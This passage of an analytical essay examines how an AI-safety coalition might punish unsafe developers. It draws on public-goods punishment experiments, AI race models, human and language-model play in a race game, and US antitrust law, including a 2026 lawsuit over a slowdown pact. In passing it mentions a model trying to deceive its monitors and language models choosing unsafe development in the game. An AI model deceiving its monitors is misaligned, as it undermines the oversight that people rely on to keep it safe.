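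At first, the fees for punishing outweighed the benefits. Fixed groups earned more with punishment than without it only from the fourth round on, and by the tenth they earned about 20 per cent more. Reshuffled groups earned more with punishment only in the last two rounds. Punishment eventually raised earnings because offenders responded by contributing more. In the fixed groups, players who were punished after contributing less than everything gave more in the next round 89 per cent of the time.

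A punisher might also save money by choosing its targets. *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2025) reports simulations of players on a grid who copied successful neighbours. Some punishers doubled both the fine and their own spending in groups where at least half the members cooperated. This eliminated free riders at a base fine about 15 per cent lower than when punishers spent most in groups made up mainly of free riders. The saving is modest, and frontier AI has far fewer developers than the simulations had players (up to 1.44 million). Still, the result suggests that an enforcer with a small budget should pursue a lone cheat among compliant members before a group that mostly ignores the rules.

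### Retaliation

Fehr and Gächter's experiment protected punishers from retaliation by keeping them anonymous. Players learned how much punishment they had received in total but not who had inflicted it, and the computer shuffled the order in which it displayed the players each round. By contrast, developers that lost a contract or states that faced new trade restrictions would know who had punished them.

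Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, added a third stage to the game in which players could pay to retaliate against those who had punished them. Students at Royal Holloway in London contributed, punished each other and then learned who had punished them. In the reshuffled groups, the targets retaliated against about a quarter of 136 punishments. Most who retaliated used at least as many points as they had received.

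The threat of retaliation alone deterred punishers. In the final round, contributions in groups that allowed retaliation averaged 3.1 tokens out of 20, compared with 1.8 when nobody could punish. In a control session where players could punish but not retaliate, contributions averaged 9.3. That session had only 12 students, so the exact gap is unreliable, but Fehr and Gächter's reshuffled groups, which also had no retaliation, averaged 12.3. The published version of the study, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), reports that groups with retaliation earned less than groups without any punishment.

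*In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) tested whether players would learn to avoid pointless fights if they had more time. In Melbourne, 120 students played for 30 rounds in fixed groups of four. Some groups could not punish. In others, players could punish anonymously once per round. In a third set, players could keep punishing one another within a round for as long as they wanted to and could afford it, and everyone could see who had done what. These players could take revenge, punish people who had failed to punish, or defend a victim.

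Contributions were about 13 tokens with either kind of punishment, much higher than without it. But in the second half of the experiment, players earned an average of 22.7 tokens per round without punishment, 27.7 with anonymous punishment, and 24.3 with open-ended punishment. The difference between open-ended punishment and no punishment was not statistically significant. Some players in the open-ended groups had started feuds, and spending on punishment there never declined.

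This is the most worrying of these experiments for a coalition that relies on peer punishment, because its members would know each other and meet again. The feuding groups cooperated about as much as the others but wasted the proceeds, so a coalition cannot judge its enforcement by compliance alone. With a central enforcer, the offender has no single rival to retaliate against, although a powerful state could still target the members it thought were behind the decision.

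### Punishing the wrong member

Some people punish those who cooperate. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same ten-round game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, from Boston to Muscat. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target. In some cities, players punished almost only free riders. In others, they also punished people who had given at least as much as the punisher, and just as harshly.

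Average contributions ranged from 90 per cent of the endowment in the most cooperative city to 29 per cent in the least, and the cities that punished cooperators most contributed least. In some cities, allowing punishment did not raise contributions. Herrmann and colleagues think revenge explains part of the pattern. Players who were punished in one round spent more on punishing cooperators in the next, perhaps because generous players were the most likely to have punished them. Punishment of cooperators was also more common in countries with weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation. That correlation comes from only 16 groups of students, so it is weak evidence of how any particular government or company would behave.

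A student who punished a cooperator lost money, whereas a developer that slows down a careful rival may win its customers. A strict developer can also embarrass a lax one by showing that a precaution is affordable. If each coalition member could decide alone whom to punish, the most cautious developers might well become targets.

Some members get punished by mistake. *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011) reports an experiment on this with 339 students in Sydney, who played 50 rounds in groups of three. In each round, every player either contributed all 20 of their tokens or kept them, and each contribution gave every member of the group 10 tokens. In three of the six conditions, the public record always identified free riders correctly but listed a contributor as a free rider 10 per cent of the time.

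The students either could not punish, could take away 3 points for every point they spent, or could take away 6 with no upper limit. Their average earnings per round, after the costs of punishment, were:

| | Accurate records | 10 per cent false records |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 22.80 | 22.02 |
| Standard punishment (3 to 1) | 23.66 | 19.10 |
| Strong punishment (6 to 1) | 25.45 | 23.48 |

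With accurate records, groups with harsher punishment earned more. With false records, groups with standard punishment earned less than groups with none. Ambrus and Greiner describe this loss as significant, but their direct comparison of group averages gave a p-value of 0.319, so it could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that standard punishment was less profitable with false records than with accurate ones, and that strong punishment did better than standard punishment when records were false. But strong punishment then left groups only about as well off as no punishment.

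Standard punishment should have worked, according to the compliance condition. Holding back gained a player 10 points. A free rider always got a bad record, while a contributor got one 10% of the time, so any penalty above 10 / (1 − 0.1), or about 11 points, would have deterred a selfish player if it followed every bad record. The other two players could impose a penalty of 12 by spending 2 points each. Yet players under standard punishment contributed less than half the time. Ambrus and Greiner suggest that free riders did not expect the others to keep punishing them, or saw little point in contributing when they might get punished anyway. Contributors who were punished unfairly were also less likely to contribute in the next round.

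False accusations can do more damage than the 4.4 units in the earlier example, because the accused member may stop complying. A coalition can reduce the problem by requiring better evidence or by not letting individual members decide whom to punish. Ambrus and Greiner (2019) report in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* that majority votes help mainly by reducing the punishment of cooperators.

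### How long does punishment take to pay off?

Most early experiments lasted about ten rounds, and in many of them punishment cost more than it gained. Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton suspected the games were too short. They had 207 people play in fixed groups of three and told each group whether the game would last ten rounds or fifty (Yong, 2008, *Why punishment is worth it in the end*). Each token spent on punishment again took three from the player punished.

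In the ten-round games, players who could punish contributed 3.6 more tokens per round than those who could not, but earned 4.7 fewer. In the fifty-round games, they contributed 9.6 more and eventually earned about 3 more. Players in the long games gave more in the first ten rounds and punished less severely, presumably because they expected to live with the consequences. In the final round, average earnings collapsed as some players tried to cheat and others punished freely.

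Punishment can raise earnings in the long run, but not reliably. In Engelmann and Nikiforakis's experiment, it did so over 30 rounds when players could not retaliate, but not when they could. In Ambrus and Greiner's 50-round experiment, even with accurate records, the standard form of punishment raised earnings by less than 1 point, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The number of rounds an AI coalition would get is hard to predict. Each round would last at least as long as it takes to discover a breach, establish who was responsible and impose a penalty. If that takes six months, fifty rounds would take 25 years. A coalition that wants more rounds in less time needs quick inspections and small, early penalties. The last round is also a problem, because a developer that expects to pull far ahead of its rivals within two years, or expects the agreement to lapse by then,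 has little to gain from later cooperation.

### An enforcer with nothing to do

A central enforcer avoids feuds between members and can apply the same standard of proof to every accusation. But it needs staff and offices even if every member complies. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons*, modelled whether self-interested players would accept that cost.

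In their model, small random groups from a larger population repeatedly get the chance to play a public goods game. Each player follows one of five strategies:

- stay out of the game and earn a fixed income
- join and contribute nothing
- contribute but never punish
- contribute, then pay to punish each free rider (peer punishment)
- contribute, and also pay into a punishment fund before the game starts (pool punishment)

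Players in the simulations tend to copy others who earn more, and occasionally try a strategy at random. A contribution costs 1 unit, which the game triples and divides among the other members of the group. If everyone contributes, each player earns 2. A player who stays out earns 1. The fund charges each member 0.7 whether or not anybody cheats, so when everyone pays into it, each earns 1.3. Peer punishers with nobody to punish each keep the full 2.

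On cost alone, then, peer punishment does better than a punishment fund. If nobody penalises players who contribute but leave the punishing to others, the mathematical solution for a population of 100 is that, in the long run, about 95 per cent of players are peer punishers and almost none pay into a fund.

Under this regime, a peer punisher and a contributor who would never punish behave identically and earn the same as long as everyone contributes. The number of non-punishers can therefore grow by chance until there are too few punishers to deter free riders. Cooperation then collapses until peer punishers re-establish themselves. An AI coalition could have the same problem, since its members might all promise to act against a cheat, but nobody would find out which of them meant it until somebody cheated.

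A fund exposes shirkers in advance because everyone can see who has paid. When the model adds a fine for players who contribute but do not pay into the fund, the outcome reverses, and in the long run the whole population pays. Average income is lower than it would be with successful peer punishment, but cooperation is much more stable. The students in the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues behaved in much the same way. Without that fine, only one player in seven pays into the fund, even when peer punishment is not an option.

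A coalition should therefore treat unpaid dues as a separate breach. This breach is also the easiest to prove, because checking whether a payment has arrived is simpler than interpreting a training log, which an inspector may misread. With *p* close to 1 and *q* close to 0, a fine only slightly larger than the dues satisfies the compliance condition and costs honest members almost nothing. The dues would probably take a much smaller share of income than in the model, where the fund consumes 35 per cent of what cooperation earns. For a large developer, its engineers' time with inspectors and the risk of leaks may cost more than the inspectors' salaries.

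Sigmund and colleagues leave out several of the costs that the experiments measured. Their players never punish contributors, and their model doesn't cover who keeps the enforcer honest. Punishment in the model also depends on players being able to stay out. If everyone has to play, both forms of punishment fail and the whole population ends up free riding. If players can opt out, they leave a game full of free riders for the fixed income outside. A few contributors can then start again in small groups and do better than those who stayed out, which gives punishers repeated chances to become established.

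In the model, a player who stays out earns the same income whatever the others do, and does them no harm. Frontier AI developers don't have this option, because a developer outside a coalition benefits from the members' caution, takes their customers while they wait, and can still cause the disaster the members are trying to prevent.

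## When does punishing unsafe AI development help, and when does it backfire?

The games described so far leave out the prize for finishing first, which is the main reason developers hurry. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models AI development as a race for that prize. Computer scientist The Anh Han of Teesside University and his co-authors have since used the model to study penalties, rewards and pledges. In their simulations, penalties sometimes make the race safer and sometimes suppress risk-taking that would have left the developers better off.

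### The race model

Two developers race to complete a fixed number of steps. In every round, each developer either takes safety precautions or ignores them. Taking precautions costs 1 and advances a developer one step, while ignoring them costs nothing and advances it 1.5 steps. The two also split 4 units of market revenue per round in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, and developers that finish together share it. In a 100-step race, the prize is worth far more than all the revenue earned along the way.

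A developer that always ignores precautions runs a certain risk of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. If it ignores them half the time, the risk is half as large. Han and colleagues score developers by their average earnings per round, so a developer that wins the same prize sooner gets a higher score. With a 60 per cent risk of disaster, their formulas give these averages:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
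|---|---|---|
| A safe developer earns | 51 | 0.6 |
| An unsafe developer earns | 61 | 31 |

A developer gets a higher payoff by ignoring precautions, whatever its rival does, but each gets 51 if both take precautions and only 31 if neither does. At this level of risk, the race has the same structure as the public goods game.

The simulations follow 100 developers that race one another in pairs. From time to time, a developer compares its earnings with another's and may copy the other's strategy, rather than working out which strategy is best. The more the other developer earns, the more likely copying is. Occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random. The researchers then calculate the share of time the population spends on each strategy in the long run.

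### Three levels of risk

Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones if the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/s, where *s* is the speed of an unsafe developer. For a speed of 1.5, that is 33 per cent. But imitation leads the population to develop safely only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 per cent. This threshold is higher because an unsafe developer that competes with a safe one takes the whole prize, and others then copy it.

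| Risk of disaster | Better for both developers | What imitation leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33 per cent | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33 to 78 per cent | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78 per cent | Safe | Safe |

Private and shared interests conflict only in the middle range of risk. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation is useful there, has no effect at higher risks, and does harm at lower ones. The boundaries depend on how much time a developer saves by neglecting safety. The conflict covers risks from 9 to 70 per cent if an unsafe developer is only 10 per cent faster than a safe one, and from 67 to 89 per cent if it is three times as fast.

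Players can sustain cooperation in many repeated games by copying each other's last move, but this doesn't work in a short race. A developer that starts out safe and then copies an unsafe rival falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up.

The original model also includes a simple form of regulation, in which an unsafe developer that is caught loses its earnings for that round. This penalty matters a lot in a race of a million steps, because the prize is distant and developers depend mainly on revenue. It hardly matters in a short race, because the offender loses 2 or 3 units and can still win 10,000. A fine on a frontier developer could fail for the same reason if it takes some of this year's revenue but leaves the developer's lead intact.

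### Slowing a rival down

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) study penalties that reduce an offender's speed. Their model includes developers that always take precautions and slow down any rival that was unsafe in the previous round, though doing so slows them down too. In practice, a developer might punish a rival by reporting misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to collaborate.

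If a penalty slows both developers by at least 1.5 steps per round, both come to a halt and neither ever wins the prize. Such a penalty is still enough to make punishers prevail over unsafe developers throughout the middle range. A safe developer facing an unsafe rival would have lost anyway, so it gives up only 1.6 units per round by stopping the race, while at a 60 per cent risk its rival gives up 61. Punishment in public goods games generally has to hurt the target much more than the punisher, but a penalty in this race doesn't have to, because the unsafe developer already has much more to lose.

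Weaker penalties achieve less. If each developer loses one step per round, the punisher stops, and the offender slows to a third of its former speed but still wins. According to the 2020 paper's derivation, punishers then prevail when the risk is above about 60 per cent, and development remains unsafe when it is between 33 and 60 per cent.

Second-order free riding is also a problem here. As in the model by Sigmund and colleagues, the number of punishers can fall by chance while everyone develops safely, until unsafe development becomes advantageous again.

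Penalties backfire when they slow the punisher only a little and the offender a lot. If punishing slows the punisher from 1 step per round to 0.7 and the offender from 1.5 to 0.5, the punisher wins the race. Punishers then spread even where the risk is below 33 per cent and both developers would have earned more by ignoring precautions. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

The 2020 paper mentions that developers might also slow each other down for bad reasons, using cyberattacks, for instance. But in the model, only safe developers punish, and they never accuse anyone by mistake. If false accusations were possible, penalties that hurt the target a lot and the punisher little would probably look worse.

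Instead of punishing unsafe rivals, a developer can reward safe ones by helping them move faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff, though this slows its own work somewhat. Rewards don't cause over-regulation in the simulations, but they have a free-rider problem of their own, since a safe developer that accepts help and gives none always does better than one that gives it. Rewarders therefore remain rare, but they still help because unsafe developers copy them, then stop giving rewards but keep taking precautions.

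To work, a reward has to speed up the recipient by more than it slows the giver. If the giver loses 1.5 steps and the recipient gains 3, rewarders prevail over unsafe developers at risks above 44 per cent. Unless rewards are this large and efficient, penalties do at least as well in the middle range of risk. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody knows the risk, and penalties when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

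### Punishing only those who pledged

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose a way to use penalties without knowing the risk. Before a race, each developer can pledge to take precautions. The pledge takes effect only if both make it, and only a developer that then breaks it faces punishment. The simulated developers follow one of five strategies:

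- pledge, keep the pledge, and punish a partner that breaks it
- pledge and keep the pledge, but leave the punishing to others
- pledge and cheat
- refuse to pledge, and ignore precautions
- refuse to pledge, but take precautions anyway

Under either of the first two strategies, a developer ignores precautions when its rival refuses to pledge, and the scheme depends on this response. In the earlier game with a common fund, an outsider earned 44 because it benefited from the members' caution. Here, an outsider faces a rival that races just as hard. At a 60 per cent risk, the outsider earns 31 instead of the 61 it would earn against a cautious rival. Two developers that keep their pledges earn 51 each, before a small deduction for pledging. The arrangement therefore meets the participation condition without punishing outsiders.

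When the risk is low, most developers refuse to pledge and ignore precautions, which in the model is the best outcome for them. In the lower part of the middle range, developers that keep their pledges and punish cheats come to dominate. At higher risks, most developers are safe without a pledge. Pledges therefore reduce both problems that penalties have without them. Powerful penalties that do little harm to the punisher no longer suppress unsafe development where the risk is low, and penalties that harm the punisher more leave less of it in the middle range. Some cheats remain if punishment harms the punisher as much as the cheat.

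The 2021 paper also replaces the developers who punish with an outside institution, such as the European Union or the United Nations, which slows pledge-breakers by 1 step or half a step per round. The results are similar. Without pledges, the institution also over-regulates at low risks. Halving its penalty reduces over-regulation but makes it less effective in the middle range. The model leaves out the institution's cost and who pays for it, so it cannot show whether a coalition would do better with a common enforcer or with peer punishment.

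A bigger difficulty is that these pledges are between two developers, but a frontier developer can't test its new model thoroughly in its race with one rival and skip the tests in its race with another. If four developers pledge and a fifth refuses, the four must either race, which defeats the purpose, or stay careful, which rewards the fifth. Han and colleagues expect larger races to give the same qualitative results, but they leave commitments among several developers to future work. This problem already affects real promises, since some of Anthropic's promises to delay depend on what all its close competitors do.

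An institution with a limited budget also has to choose between attracting members and getting them to comply. Ogbo, Song and Han (2025), in *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, study this choice in a game where two firms profit most if they adopt different technologies. The firms can commit to doing so, and the one with the more profitable technology then compensates the other. For the same budget, rewarding firms that kept their commitments produced more coordination than punishing those that didn't, especially when the budget was small. In the version where coordination was most profitable, moving reward money from compliance to recruitment made the results worse. The advantage of rewards may not carry over to a race, because these firms aren't racing and each unit spent on punishment reduces the target's payoff by only one unit, compared with three in most of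 the experiments on punishment.

### People in the race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had people play the developers. They recruited participants online, 44 per cent of them from South Africa, and analysed the choices of 338. Each played a company racing against one other, with the same speeds and payoffs per round as in the model. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so the average was nine. The leader at the end won 100 units.

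Only the winner, or both players in a tie, faced a risk of disaster. The risk rose with the share of rounds they had played unsafely. A player who had been unsafe in every round faced a risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted in advance that players would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no significant difference. A standard test of players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. The researchers later added a 10 per cent group, and their test statistics indicate somewhat more unsafe play in that group than in the other two, although a figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction.

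The imitation model matches people's choices poorly when it assumes strong imitation. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version predicts unsafe choices 98 per cent of the time at a maximum risk of 60 per cent, but only 2 per cent of the time at a maximum risk of 90 per cent. People made unsafe choices in 56 per cent of the first five rounds, averaged over all three groups. Fernández Domingos and Han can fit the model to their data only by assuming that players imitate success very weakly and often choose strategies at random.

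The rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice. The odds that a player would make an unsafe choice were a little more than twice as high if the rival had just made one. Players whose first choice was unsafe were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had been safe in the previous round, the odds of an unsafe choice rose by about a third for each step a player was behind. This association was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. The pattern was different after a player's own unsafe move. The researchers had not planned any of these analyses in advance, and they warn that the associations may not be causal.

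The experiment did not test sanctions, since players could not penalise a rival or make a binding pledge. If people mostly respond to what a rival has just done, stopping the first breach quickly might matter more than increasing the penalty, but this remains a hypothesis until someone adds penalties to the game. People may also respond differently to the threat of an accident than to the threat of punishment by a rival.

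### Language models in the race

In a study published in August 2026, Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player game, with 60 sequences of choices from each, and compared them with 340 of the human players. In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and 54 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, which was close to the human average. The share for the three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

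The human players' behaviour varied more than GPT-5-nano's, although their averages were similar. The researchers grouped similar sequences and found eleven common patterns, with about 13 per cent of the sequences fitting none of them. Human players showed all eleven patterns, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three mostly safe ones.

The models' instructions affected their choices more than the game itself did. In the models that Pham and colleagues tested with a range of personas, changing the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very risk-seeking raised the share of unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points. Two OpenAI models did not become steadily more or less safe as the number of players in the race grew from three to five.

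It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. When the researchers questioned one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37 per cent of the time and expected payoffs 17 per cent. They did not report the same test for the seven models whose play they compared with people's.

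This study did not test sanctions either, and Pham and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory. If a coalition used simulated developers to test its enforcement rules, the results might depend more on its choice of model and instructions than on the rules.

### The assumptions behind over-regulation

The warning about over-regulation depends heavily on whether the model measures developers' earnings per round or over the whole race. In a race with a 10 per cent risk, two unsafe developers each average 69 units per round and two safe ones 51, so ignoring precautions looks better for both. But the unsafe developers finish in 67 rounds instead of 100, so each expects about 4,600 units over the whole race, compared with 5,100 for a safe developer. They do better per round only because they get the money sooner. Measuring earnings this way makes sense if developers can go straight on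 to another race of the same kind. If there is only one race and developers care about their total earnings, the range of risks in which unsafe development is better for both almost disappears. Private and shared interests then conflict at risks from less than 1 per cent up to about 66 per cent.

The same change weakens mild penalties. Slowing an offender that still wins reduces its earnings per round but not the prize. To deter a developer that cares only about its total earnings, a penalty has to stop it from winning. An unsafe developer that moves at 1.5 times the normal speed finishes a twelve-month race in eight months, so it would still win after a delay of less than four months.

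Disasters in the model hurt only the developers. The 2019 paper reports that the results still hold when developers share the damage, but it does not count harm to anyone else. At a 10 per cent risk for each developer, two unsafe developers lose their advantage over two safe ones, even by the model's own scoring, if each disaster does outsiders more than about 12,200 units of harm, which is only slightly more than the prize. The break-in at Hugging Face harmed a company that was not taking part in the safety exercise, and a loss of control over a frontier system could do far more damage. Low risk to developers is therefore not enough reason to leave unsafe development unpunished.

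Nobody knows the actual risk for a frontier model, or how much time a developer saves by skipping precautions. This uncertainty is Han and colleagues' main argument for voluntary pledges. But if the possible harm to outsiders is large, it is also an argument for penalties that apply to everyone, because pledges let developers decide whether to take a risk they bear only part of.

The simulated developers also copy success instead of planning ahead. In the model, safe development prevails when the risk is 90 per cent. But even at that risk, a developer certain that its rival would be unsafe would earn about 8 by being unsafe and only 0.6 by being safe, so a planner that expected a race would join it. Planning can also help, because at risks above about 67 per cent, a developer certain that its rival will be safe does best by being safe too. In that range, reliable inspections might be enough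 without penalties.

All developers in these models have the same speed, costs and chance of a disaster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) makes them differ in one respect by placing them in networks where some have many more connections than others. This makes unsafe behaviour less common and reduces the need for regulation. But having more connections is different from having more computing power or money. A leader that is far enough ahead can take precautions that would make a close competitor lose the race, and it can survive penalties that would ruin a smaller company.

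Han himself is among the critics of the focus on a single winner. In their review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) point out that open-source and proprietary models can coexist and serve different markets. Developers may also cooperate on safety tests or agree to share exceptional profits. Han and colleagues add that most race models leave out users, whose distrust after a public failure could make a careless developer less successful.

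If finishing second is also profitable, a careful developer loses less by being careful and is less tempted to cut corners. But punishing a rival then means giving up more profit. A safe developer in the model loses little by stopping the whole race, because it would otherwise have earned almost nothing. A real company in second place, with its own customers and revenue, would have much more to lose.

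## Can competing developers lawfully punish one another?

In the race models, a developer can slow down an unsafe rival whenever it is willing to accept the loss to itself. In the United States, developers that agreed among themselves to do this could end up in court, because antitrust law protects competition and treats agreements between rivals with suspicion. The members of a cartel promise each other to produce less, check that nobody cheats and punish those who do. A pacing agreement, a joint commitment by developers to limit how fast they advance AI capabilities, would need similar promises, checks and punishments. The developers' purpose would be different, but courts don't always consider purpose.

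### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal per se, including agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. Once a plaintiff proves such an agreement, the defendants cannot justify it. Courts assess most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Holland & Knight, a law firm that has published guidance on pacing agreements, expects the choice between the two standards to decide the outcome.

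A violation under either standard requires an agreement. A developer that delays a model on its own initiative does not violate Section 1, even if its rivals then do the same for their own reasons.

Safety is a weaker defence than one might expect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the legal researcher Nicholas Felstead (2026) concludes that a court might refuse to count safety as a benefit even under the rule of reason. But he thinks judges might be more lenient with AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never dealt with the developers.

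Punishment also raises the problem of group boycotts, in which competitors agree not to deal with another company or pressure others not to. The scheme in *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941) closely resembled a pact with its own enforcement. Dressmakers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. Their guild sent inspectors into shops, ran tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy, and fined members who supplied a blacklisted shop. The Supreme Court held that the scheme was illegal, and would have been even if copying the dresses were against the law.

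The Court later became less strict. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative of office-supply shops had expelled a member. The Court said the expulsion was automatically illegal only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something the member needed to compete.

### From shared findings to a joint cut-off

Sharing safety findings is the least risky form of cooperation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss instead of the triple damages that antitrust plaintiffs normally receive. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks well-drafted safety projects could qualify. He also points to a 2015 antitrust exemption for companies that share information about cyber threats,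 though it is uncertain how much AI safety research it covers.

Legality depends largely on what the developers tell each other. A warning that a model tried to deceive its monitors alerts rivals to a danger, while a planned release date shows them how fast they need to move. Findings about unreleased models may well reveal both. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated models together in 2025, they concentrated on models already released, and Felstead suggests they may have done so because they feared regulators.

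Developers can probably also adopt a common test, since courts usually judge technical standards under the rule of reason. But established companies could design the test to keep others out. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, packed a meeting of a fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against them. An AI test that took months of computing time could exclude a small developer in the same way.

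Deciding what happens after a model fails the test is harder. According to Holland & Knight, a court would view an agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from an agreement to slow down together. Developers would therefore be legally safest if they shared a test and each decided alone how to respond to a bad result. But then failing the test would have no agreed consequence, which is the weakness critics see in developers' current testing.

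An agreement to slow training is much riskier. Developers could agree to limit their computing power, the kinds of training they carry out, or their use of AI to improve AI. A court could treat any of these limits as a restriction on output, and the law that protects joint research expressly excludes such restrictions. The developers could reply that they still sell their existing models and compete on price. Improving a product more slowly is not obviously the same as producing less of it, but Felstead considers a formal pause at risk of per se treatment.

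Jointly cutting off a rule-breaker is riskier still. Suppose four developers agree not to sell computing power or model access to a fifth because it trained a model faster than the pact allows. This would be a group boycott in support of an output restriction, and the four would probably control things the fifth needs. The fifth could sue under antitrust law for triple damages, which would give it a powerful way to retaliate. In Nikiforakis's experiments, the threat of retaliation was enough to discourage most punishment.

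Each of the four developers could generally stop dealing with the fifth lawfully if it made that decision alone, but acting alone is expensive. The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment could have punished more cheaply together but had no way to coordinate. Antitrust law similarly limits coordination among developers.

### Buist v. Anthropic

The first lawsuit over pacing came six days after Amodei's September essay. On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly, and that subscribers get less for their money as a result. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman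 Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs are seeking triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

The complaint has no leaked emails or secret witnesses. It relies almost entirely on what executives said in public:

- On 12 September, Amodei proposed that companies coordinate, and wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".
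- The same day Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with him, which the plaintiffs treat as accepting an offer.
- Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation.
- The day after that, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows intent. They say that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the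 plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

The public statements are better evidence of enthusiasm than of a bargain, because they do not show how much any company promised to slow down or for how long. The only step Altman clearly promised to match was admitting evaluators, which does not by itself delay a model. Lehane's remark is more awkward for the defendants because it confirms private contacts, but companies can talk about safety without agreeing to a limit. The plaintiffs would also have to show how much better their chatbots would have been without the alleged deal.

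SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed both moves on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November, a federal judge had refused to separate the company from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision does not settle whether there was an agreement or whether it was illegal.

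Even a weak lawsuit can discourage developers from joining a coalition, because the damages could be large. Suppose a pact covers companies with 10 million subscribers in total, and a court finds that it cost each subscriber $1 a month for a year. The loss is $120 million, which is tripled to $360 million in damages, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one defendant. A developer outside the pact doesn't face this risk, so it counts against joining in the participation condition.

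### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver. In early October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. As the headline indicates, the administration was hostile and described the bid as an attempt to dig a "moat", meaning protection from competitors.

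Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, had already said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He said this was his personal opinion and that Trump would set the government's policy on AI.

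OpenAI holds that companies need no antitrust waiver to talk about safety. Several antitrust experts agree, noting that the authorities already allow companies to share information about cybersecurity. The best argument for leaving the law alone is that judges can tell useful cooperation from collusion case by case, while exemptions tend to protect both. This argument is strongest for shared findings and common tests. It is weaker for a pause, because a developer would have to risk years of litigation before learning whether the pause was legal.

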